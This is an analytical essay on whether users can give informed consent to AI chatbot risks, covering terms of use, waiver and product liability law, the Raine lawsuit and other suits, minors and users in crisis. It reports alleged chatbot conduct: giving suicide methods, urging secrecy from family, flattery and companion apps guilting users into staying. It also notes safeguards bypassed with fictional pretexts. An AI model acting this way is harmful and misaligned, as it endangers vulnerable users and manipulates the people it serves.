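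An accident record is most useful when the next jump will be much like the previous ones. Skydiving equipment and training usually change slowly enough that people can use last year's deaths to help estimate this year's risk. Passengers on the Titan submersible could learn much less from its earlier dives, because each dive could weaken the hull. AI users may have a similar problem if a company replaces its model every few months, since a good record for one version may not apply to the next.

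### The case for enforcing waivers

Operators say waivers keep prices down and make it possible to offer some activities at all. After the Miller verdict, PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear verdict could impact ski area insurance market* (2025) reported concerns that insurance for ski resorts could become more expensive or harder to get. A large resort can probably spread higher premiums across many visitors, but a small skydiving centre may have to close if no insurer will cover it.

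Compensation for deaths alone would probably not make tandem skydiving unaffordable. If one customer died every 500,000 jumps and each death led to a payment of $12.4 million, roughly what Miller was due, the payments would average about $25 a jump. Many deaths would involve no negligence, which would lower the cost. But legal fees and claims for serious injuries, which are much more common than deaths, could raise it considerably.

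Skydiving businesses operate in Britain, where they cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by their negligence. This is some evidence that the sport can survive without such waivers. However, American damages are often higher, and Britain's public health service pays for much of an injured person's care, so an American operator without waivers might face larger claims.

The argument from personal freedom does not depend on insurance costs. An adult may prefer a cheaper jump to the right to sue, just as she may prefer skydiving to a safer hobby. If courts refused to enforce the waiver, she could still jump, but she might have to pay for protection she does not want. Even in *Tunkl*, the California Supreme Court did not object to private agreements in which one person voluntarily takes on a risk in return for something.

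This argument works best when customers have a real choice about the waiver. The skydiving contract in *Jones v. Dressel* let customers pay more to keep the right to sue for negligence. A customer who understands that offer and turns it down has probably accepted the risk of the operator's carelessness. Hanks could only sign or take the four children home, so his signature mostly showed that he wanted to go snowtubing.

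## AI terms of use: what a click can establish

Gregory Hanks read the snowtubing waiver before he signed it. People who use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok have also accepted a contract about risk, but few of them have read it, and some accepted it by typing a question. A court may still enforce parts of that contract, because American contract law does not require people to read what they agree to, but informed consent requires much more than contract law does.

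### What the companies ask users to accept

The table compares four companies' US consumer terms: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's general terms (2026), and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI is the SpaceX company that now offers Grok, xAI's chatbot. All four companies provide their services "as is", without promising that the services are accurate or fit for any purpose, and cap what they would pay if something goes wrong. The $20 subscription in the table is only an example.

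| Terms | Risk language | Cap for a free user | Cap after a year at $20 a month | Conduct the cap does not cover |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Outputs are "at your sole risk" | $100 | $240 | None named |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Use is "solely at your own risk" | $100 | $120 | None named |
| Google, July 2026 | Services come "as is" | $200 | $240 | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
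| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | Outputs are "at your sole risk" | $100 | $240 | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct |

Each company adds that its limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court could award more. Anthropic's terms are the strictest as written. They exclude all damages, including direct ones, under any legal theory, and the cap matters only if a court rejects that exclusion. Anthropic and SpaceXSI also require consumers to indemnify them, which means covering the company's costs if someone else sues over the consumer's use. A free user could therefore owe the company far more than the terms would let her recover from it. OpenAI and Google require indemnity only from businesses.

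Only SpaceXSI's liability clauses mention personal injury, and none of the four companies mentions death in its risk clauses. Titan's waiver mentioned it nine times. This is partly because most chatbot mistakes waste people's time or lose them money rather than harm their health. But people also ask chatbots about medicines and symptoms, and they would not learn from these clauses how seriously a wrong answer could harm them.

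The terms also affect how an injured user can bring a claim. OpenAI requires private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. SpaceXSI requires lawsuits to be filed in one of two Texas counties. Both companies bar class actions. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $100, so the ban on class actions may matter more than the cap.

Businesses get better terms than consumers. OpenAI promised in a 2025 version of its business agreement that its services would work largely as their documentation describes. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) includes a similar promise, though the remedy is a repair or a partial refund. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not include one. All three companies cap both sides' liability at 12 months' fees. They also promise to defend customers against claims that the service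 infringes someone's intellectual property, but they make no similar promise about injuries. Customers of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* in its Business Edition start from the same general terms as consumers and accept some additional ones.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' contracts, reports that OpenAI's 2026 business terms keep the 12-month cap. It reports that they also rule out any liability for beta features, and quotes the phrase "use at your own risk". A business may therefore have the least protection when it tries the newest features, which it also knows least about.

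### When a click makes a contract

American courts generally ask whether users had fair notice of a website's terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, required "reasonably conspicuous notice" and an action that unambiguously shows assent. The website's notice was in tiny grey type, with links that hardly stood out from the surrounding text, and the court refused to hold users to the terms.

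A box marked "I agree" next to a visible link usually passes this test, while a link at the foot of a page that nobody has to click usually fails. Many sites do something in between, such as printing "By continuing, you agree to our terms" near a sign-up button, and courts examine the size, colour and position of the words. All four AI companies treat use of the service as agreement. Google applies its terms even to people who have not signed in, and they may never click anything that mentions the terms.

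In August 2026, a federal judge refused to let xAI use a clause in its terms to move a Grok user's proposed privacy class action from California to Texas. The judge found that the platform, including its sign-up and chat screens, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, Law360 reported in *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

The judge was deciding where the case should be heard, not whether Grok's risk clauses are fair, and other courts need not follow the ruling. Still, the same reasoning could defeat a risk clause, because someone who has not agreed to the terms has not agreed to any clause in them. SpaceXSI could probably fix the problem with a larger notice and a box to tick, which would strengthen its contract but might leave users no better informed about the dangers.

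### What the click shows about consent

Suppose a 35-year-old woman opens a ChatGPT account, accepts the terms, and asks whether she can safely take two medicines together. She meets some of the conditions for valid consent, because she is an adult and nobody is forcing her to use ChatGPT, since she could ask a pharmacist. But her click does not prove either of these things. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and a click looks the same whether it comes from a calm adult, a child, someone in a crisis, or an employee whose manager has told her to use the product.

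The information condition is harder to meet. The terms include a warning that answers may be wrong and should not replace professional advice. This is true and useful, but it doesn't include how often the model gets drug interactions wrong or how serious the errors are, so she could not use it to decide whether a quick answer is worth the risk.

A click is weakest as evidence that the user understood the terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and warned that the site might share their data with employers and the National Security Agency. Some 93% of the students agreed to the terms,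 and 98% missed these clauses.

The study is good evidence that accepting an AI company's terms shows almost nothing about what a user knows, because opening a chatbot feels much more like joining a social network than boarding a submersible. The students may have been unusually trusting because they joined the network at a researcher's request, and people might read more carefully before doing something they know to be dangerous.

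Authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense also requires understanding. The woman with the two medicines intended to open an account. She did not knowingly take on responsibility for the company's mistakes, and she probably did not know that anyone had asked her to.

### Whether better warnings would help

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that requiring clearer and fuller warnings rarely works. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them well, and people must read, understand and use them, so a failure at any stage defeats the purpose. Each disclosure may look reasonable by itself, but nobody has time for all the ones they receive in a year. They also argue that shorter forms do not solve the problem, because a complicated choice remains complicated in plain words.

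They also argue that disclosure rules can do harm, since lawmakers may pass them instead of rules that would work better, and companies may use them to defend against liability. This is a concern for relying on consent to govern AI, because a longer warning that nobody reads could strengthen a company's defence in court without making its users safer.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is less convincing against disclosures that experts can use. Few consumers would read a table of error rates, but journalists, insurers and hospital buyers might, and their advice could reach people who never saw the table. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that people usually want advice rather than data. Publishing the facts can therefore be worthwhile even if it does not produce individual consent.

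A warning beside an answer is more likely to work than one in a contract. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving out the model's final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. The 400 participants worked on law-school reasoning questions or estimated quantities from pictures. They answered each question alone, then saw the model's advice and answered again.

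These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who distrusts everything will reject some correct answers along with some errors. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly trusting or distrusting the model. A disclaimer can therefore change behaviour without giving people the knowledge that informed consent requires.

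More specific warnings may work better. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the system began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The benefit depends on the system expressing uncertainty when its answers are more likely to be wrong, which takes engineering and testing.

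Companies can also name particular uses to avoid. OpenAI's *Service Terms* tell customers not to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. This gives a doctor a specific instruction to follow, unlike the general warning that "output may not always be accurate", which applies equally to a recipe and a diagnosis.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to describe in advance

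A rocket company has to describe the hazards of one vehicle making one kind of trip, but a chatbot company does not know what its customers will do. One may want a recipe, another may want help leaving a violent partner, and a third may paste code the chatbot wrote into software that controls a machine. The company could measure and publish error rates for common uses, and should probably do so for medicine and law. It could never cover every use, and a list of them all would be too long to read.

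The product can also change after the user has accepted the terms. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and the company began reversing it within days. OpenAI later explained that its routine tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve a release specifically checked for flattery. Someone who had accepted OpenAI's terms in March was using a noticeably different product at the end of April, with risks that OpenAI had missed.

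Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that its services "are novel and will change", and treats continued use after an update to the terms as acceptance. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm users, but the model's behaviour can change without the terms changing. Under FAA guidance, by comparison, a spaceflight operator should tell a passenger if the vehicle's safety record worsens after she signs.

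People discover some of an AI model's abilities only after its release. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model was already on sale, so no warning written at its release could have mentioned this. This discovery was welcome, but users can find dangerous abilities, or ways around a safeguard, through the same kind of experiment.

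The Titan case suggested a distinction between unknowns that remain after sensible testing and those that remain because nobody ran an available test. AI products have both kinds. Nobody could have tried every useful phrase on Kojima's model, but OpenAI could have tested its April update for flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. A user who accepts "unknown" risks from a chatbot cannot tell which kind she is accepting unless the company tells her what it tested.

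### A chatbot under the *Tunkl* test

If a user is injured and the company points to its terms, a California court might turn to the six features in *Tunkl*, the case of the patient who signed a hospital's release. California law governs the OpenAI and Google terms, while SpaceXSI has chosen Texas law. A $100 cap is not a full release, but someone with a serious injury would hardly notice the difference. This is how the features might apply to a widely used chatbot:

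| *Tunkl* feature | A widely used chatbot |
|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Probably. States have begun to regulate AI companies, though much less closely than hospitals |
| Some people need the service as a practical matter | Disputed. A hobbyist can do without it, but some workers and disabled people may depend on it |
| Anyone who meets the conditions can use it | Yes |
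| The need for the service gives the company much more bargaining power | Partly. Users can switch to a rival, but its terms will be similar |
| Customers must take a standard contract and cannot pay more to keep their protection | Yes. A paid subscription raises the cap slightly but does not remove it |
| The company controls the customer or her property | Weak for a chatbot that only gives advice, stronger for an AI agent with access to her files or email |

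A court can reject a waiver that has only some of the features, so an injured user would have a respectable argument. The company would have one too, because Hugo Tunkl was in pain in a hospital's admission room, whereas most people who open a chatbot could close the window and look elsewhere. For now, a court might well treat a chatbot used for entertainment like skydiving, and one that a person needs for her job more like hospital care. This would be awkward for a company that offers both kinds of user the same product under the same terms.

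The control feature will probably become more important. SpaceXSI already makes consumers responsible for the actions Grok takes on their behalf, including dealings with financial institutions, but clicking an approval prompt may not give users real control over those actions.

### Product liability and the limits of a disclaimer

*Tunkl* covers claims that a company was careless. If the user claims instead that the chatbot was a defective product, the company's terms will usually protect it even less. The leading statement of the rule is section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that the American Law Institute wrote to guide judges. Under it, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product.

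The rule grew out of cases such as *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Ten days after Claus Henningsen gave his wife, Helen, a new Plymouth, the steering failed and she hit a wall. The purchase contract limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply this limit to her injuries, partly because the big American carmakers all used the same warranty and buyers could not bargain for a better one. The four AI companies' terms are not identical, but a buyer who dislikes a $100 liability cap will find little improvement by switching between them.

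The argument for the rule resembles the Connecticut Supreme Court's argument against the waiver in *Hanks*, since a product's maker also knows more than the buyer and can spread the cost of injuries. The Restatement's commentary leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could accept less protection in return for some benefit, but a person who clicks through a chatbot's sign-up page is not in that position.

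An injured user must still persuade a court that the chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. Courts have only begun to decide this, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI as far as they concerned the app's design. The user must then prove a defect. Under the 1998 Restatement, courts generally judge a product's design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative, so even "strict" liability is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

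The rule covers injuries to people but not purely financial losses. The cap will probably not stop a claim by someone who ends up in hospital because of a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose, but it may well decide how much someone recovers if a wrong answer about tax costs them $5,000.

In a product case, a clear and specific warning can still defeat a claim that the company failed to warn, and a jury may reduce the award to someone who ignored the warning. But under the Restatement's commentary, a maker cannot rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the design safer. For example, a company that knows how to stop its chatbot from recommending a fatal dose cannot rely on telling users to check the answer.

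Companies still rely on their terms in injury cases, as OpenAI did against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The EU's newer product liability rules remove much of the uncertainty about such terms by barring makers from excluding product liability by contract.

### The dispute over assumption of risk

Even without an enforceable waiver, a company can argue that the user knew the danger and went ahead. In *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the law professor Amy Stein warned that this defence could become much more important than most scholars expected. Early users of AI are often eager to try it, so a company can easily show that they acted voluntarily, but it will have a much harder time showing that they knew the risks of a new and complicated technology.

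Courts could make a serious mistake by treating a general awareness that new technology is risky as enough for assumption of risk, because most injured users could then lose. Requiring users to understand how machine learning works would also be a serious mistake, because almost no company could use the defence. Stein avoids this second mistake by separating knowledge of a technology's dangers from an explanation of how it works. A patient can understand that a model misses some tumours without understanding how it reads a scan.

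She proposes to rebuild the defence on the model of informed consent. It would depend on disclosure in product claims and on an objective standard of knowledge in negligence claims, presumably what a reasonable user would have understood. The advantage is that a company could use the defence only if it had given a meaningful warning. A patient whose hospital never told her it was using AI could not have assumed the risk.

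In the law review note *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) argues that the assumption of risk defence does not belong in these cases, because many people do not know what harms AI has already caused and because those harms do not fit the defence's purposes or established limits. He thinks applying it would revive a harsh older version of the doctrine and let developers escape liability completely, though he accepts that they may limit their liability in other ways.

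Defendants could escape liability completely mainly through primary assumption of risk. If a California judge decided that false answers were an inherent risk of chatbots, as moguls are of skiing, a user could lose her case even if she had never heard of the problem. Stein's approach would at least make her knowledge relevant, much as Justice Kennard wanted in *Knight v. Jewett*.

The two scholars disagree less about today's products than their conclusions suggest. On either view, a user who scrolled past a general warning should usually be able to sue, because she has not given anything like informed consent. Their main disagreement is about a company that warns users much better. Suppose a company tells a lawyer plainly that its tool invents court cases and makes her confirm that she will check each one, but she files the tool's work without reading it. It seems fair to reduce her compensation,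 but Chamberlain's position would make that harder unless the court used ordinary rules on shared fault.

Stein's proposal has a different weakness, because informed consent works imperfectly even in clinical trials, where volunteers get far more explanation than any chatbot offers. An objective standard could also treat an uninformed user as informed, as the North Carolina consent statute does with patients. A court that adopts her model would need to look at both the warning's wording and evidence that users understand it.

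### The case for leaving more to contract

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks contracts should play a larger part. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that the parties to a deal are usually best placed to divide the foreseeable risks, because courts and regulators know less about the particular use. He also argues that lawsuits pay a few people large sums and others nothing. An AI company could offer generous compensation to a florist who automates routine work, but accept much less of the risk when the customer is a hospital.

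Negotiating millions of such contracts would normally cost too much, so Ball suggests AI systems could do it. Each customer's system would bargain with the company's, using risk estimates, and the contract could include payments to outsiders who are harmed. Companies that took part would gain protection from tort claims. Lawmakers would set minimum standards for the contracts, as they do for insurance, and developers would have to publish basic facts about training, reliability and testing.

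Ball does not defend the terms that consumers now accept. He doubts that software companies' traditional freedom from liability will last for AI, and is unsure how much longer it should. He says his scheme would not handle catastrophic risks by itself, because managers tend to ignore losses too large to plan for.

Informed consent is most plausible as a basis for governing AI use by businesses, which already receive performance promises and caps on both sides' liability. A company's lawyers can read the contract, compare suppliers and buy insurance for the remaining risk. Consumers currently have none of this help. An AI negotiator might give them some, since it would at least read the terms. But they would need to trust that it was working for them, particularly if the company offering the terms had built it.

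In a simpler experiment, a chatbot company could offer the same choice as the skydiving centre in *Jones v. Dressel*, by selling one subscription with the usual liability cap and a more expensive one that keeps the customer's full right to sue. This would weaken the fifth *Tunkl* objection, and the price difference would show customers the company's own estimate of what its mistakes might cost, which the current terms do not include.

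## Chatbots, minors and people in crisis: when the user cannot give valid consent

A choice between two liability terms helps only customers who can weigh them. Many chatbot users are children, and some adults use chatbots during a psychotic episode or while thinking about suicide. These are vulnerable users, meaning that age, illness, crisis or dependence weakens their capacity to decide or makes their choices less voluntary. Better terms would do little for them, because they might be unable to give valid consent even after reading every word.

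### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they bring seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

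The Raines blame the product's design, citing its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting short the safety testing of the model, GPT-4o. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. If so, the company had evidence about his state of mind that it could not have obtained from a sign-up form.

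The complaint gives only one side's account. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, noted that it hardly mentions any attempts by the model to steer Adam towards help, and that Adam often got around the model's safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. Ball still thought the alleged facts looked bad for OpenAI.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to press reports on the filing, it made these arguments:

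- Adam's "misuse" or "unauthorized use" may have contributed to his death. He lacked the parental permission that the terms require, and he broke rules against discussing self-harm and bypassing safeguards (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*).
- Users agree that they use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", a clause that NBC News found in the filing.
- ChatGPT did not cause his death. He had shown risk factors for years, and it directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).
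- Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, bars the family's claims (IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*).

The argument about permission is hard to reconcile with the "sole risk" clause. If Adam had no permission, he also lacked the approval that OpenAI requires before a 16-year-old can accept its terms. California's Family Code generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die, so the clause may give OpenAI little protection here.

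Misuse is a more serious defence, but in California a maker generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee. A company that prohibits discussion of suicide and builds a system to detect it has plainly foreseen it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Adam's use of fictional pretexts is better evidence for OpenAI, though a jury would also want to know how easily those pretexts worked.

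The 100 referrals show that the safeguards did something, but a jury would need to read the full chat history to judge whether the rest of the conversation undid it. OpenAI also reported that Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people around him and felt ignored. This supports the company's argument that other things contributed to his death, but also suggests that telling him again to talk to someone was unlikely to be enough.

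Section 230 may not protect OpenAI, because it covers services that carry other people's words, whereas OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies. Consent matters only if ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, so the causation argument could defeat the family's claims even if all the company's other defences fail.

### The coordinated cases

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' lawsuit with 11 others in a proceeding called JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). He paused them all until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it.

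Most of these cases do not involve children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight cases discussed in the original motion. Those who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. At least one of the 12 lawsuits concerns a person killed by a user, which raises separate questions about consent.

Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 the proceeding included 33 lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

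One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family is right, a system that screened only for known risk factors would have missed him.

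### Is a chatbot a product?

Under the Restatement, a company's terms generally cannot bar a claim that a defective product injured someone. If ChatGPT is legally a service rather than a product, those terms could matter more, although courts could still refuse to enforce them.

The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI companion app in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that the chatbot's output was speech users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage.

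Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product for claims about specific design features. An article on Mondaq treats the question as open. Both descriptions are defensible, because she was deciding only whether the claims could go forward if the allegations were true. The parties settled before she reached the merits.

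The court in the California proceeding does not appear to have ruled on the question. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings there, according to the National Law Review. In a separate suicide case, Google makes the related argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

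Courts took different approaches in earlier social media cases. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook resembled a service, while a federal judge considered each challenged function separately. The second approach seems to fit chatbots better, because a memory feature or a missing age check is a design choice that works the same way for millions of people, even if every conversation is different.

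Families may also be able to win without settling whether a chatbot is a product, because ordinary negligence does not require one. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that in the eight new lawsuits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. For example, they object to the company rating its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

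These too are only allegations, but if OpenAI falsely told a parent that ChatGPT was safe, and she let her son use it for that reason, her permission was not informed. The states also have a practical advantage over the families, because a state enforcing its own consumer law has not accepted OpenAI's terms and is generally not bound by the liability cap.

### Minors

OpenAI's minimum age of 13 matches the age at which American privacy law stops requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. Congress wrote that law to protect children's information, so the age limit is weak evidence that a 13-year-old can judge the risks of confiding in a chatbot.

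Older teenagers are a harder case. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that reasoning ability reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint in emotional situations kept developing past 18. A 16-year-old may therefore understand a risk disclosure as well as an adult but still make worse decisions than an adult would when upset and alone with a chatbot.

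A parent's permission only partly fills this gap. The Raines describe a product that began as a homework helper, and a parent who permits a homework helper has not knowingly permitted a confidant. The rules for clinical research and spaceflight, and some states' laws on waivers, give parents less power to consent for a child than a chatbot's terms do.

### Adults whose judgement is impaired

In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). If he was well when he opened his account, his consent may have been valid, but he may have been unable to reconsider it once he was delusional.

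His diagnosis alone would not show that he lacked capacity. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) found that about three-quarters of hospital patients with depression, and about half of those with schizophrenia, performed adequately on every test of decision-making about treatment. A rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would shut out many people who can decide for themselves.

A chatbot company is better placed than most sellers to notice a change in a customer's capacity to consent, because users may describe their moods to the chatbot in detail. A ski resort, for example, learns nothing about a pass holder's mood after the sale.

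### Dependence that grows with use

Consent also has to stay voluntary. A chatbot user is formally as free to leave as a trial volunteer, but leaving is harder for someone who has come to rely on the chatbot for company.

In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it, and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

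Some companies make it harder for users to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 user farewells to popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. These apps are specialised, so the finding may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but it shows that a company's design can affect whether use remains voluntary.

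### A product that weakens the judgement it relies on

A bar customer may be sober when she orders her first drink, but her agreement to the tenth is worth much less because the alcohol has impaired her judgement. Many US states forbid bars to serve someone who is visibly drunk. A chatbot that flatters its users or confirms their delusions could also impair their judgement, and the company could then cite their continued use as evidence that they still consent.

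Cheng and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of a mild version of this in ordinary users. In their comparison, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

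These effects are far from psychosis, and books, friends and religions also change people's judgement without invalidating their choices. The concern is strongest when someone can no longer question what the chatbot has told her, a state that researchers cannot ethically induce in healthy volunteers.

The product can also change during a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. Dependent users, who find it hardest to stop, tend to have longer conversations, so the product may be least safe for them.

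Feinberg's theory allows interrupting the conversation as soft paternalism if the user's choices are no longer substantially voluntary. It is difficult to know when that has happened.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, when Altman said about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. The last column applies the company's percentages to that total.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
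|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI defined these categories with the help of clinicians and used automated tools to look for them in conversations, but it did not diagnose anyone. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the results substantially. For example, if its tools wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those false alarms alone would exceed the estimate for psychosis or mania. Missing people who hide their distress would instead make the estimates too low.

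We also can't tell from the table how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. In a 2023 federal survey, about 5% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. But a crisis undermines consent even if the company did not cause it. On these figures, the provider of a popular chatbot should expect many users every week whose capacity to consent is in doubt.

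In a later study, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming an implausible belief. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them than to other conversations. High satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence that vulnerable users are making sound choices.

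### Checking ages and involving parents

According to Ball's account of the complaint, the Raines want a court to order age verification, parental consent, parental controls and warnings about dependence. They also want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide methods and alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and they want an independent monitor to audit it quarterly. Parental consent and warnings would improve consent, while most of the other measures would protect a child regardless of what she or her parents had agreed to.

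OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the lawsuit. A parent can link her account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. She cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert her if it detects signs of acute distress. This is a reasonable compromise between safety and a teenager's privacy, though it does not protect a child whose parents never link an account.

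In January 2026, the company began using age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, which adults can remove by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Any such system will miss some minors and misclassify some adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. It would miss 10 minors and put 45 adults under teenage restrictions. A stricter system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults, and each adult who objects has to hand over a sensitive image. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, many of them submitted to settle disputes about age.

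A less intrusive method is for the phone or computer to send apps the user's age range, based on what a parent entered during setup. Operating systems are due to start doing this in January 2027 under a 2025 California law. Apps receive less information about their users this way, but the method depends on the parent entering the right age and the child having her own device or account.

### Crisis protocols and California's SB 243

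California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which arguably includes general-purpose chatbots. As enacted, it requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
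- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors
- report each year, from July 2027, on their crisis referrals and protocols

An injured user can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law's main strength is its crisis protocol, which protects every user regardless of age or what they have accepted. The duties to minors are weaker because they apply only when the company knows that a user is a child. A company that doesn't check ages may have fewer obligations than one that checks carefully, although age signals from phones could make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know.

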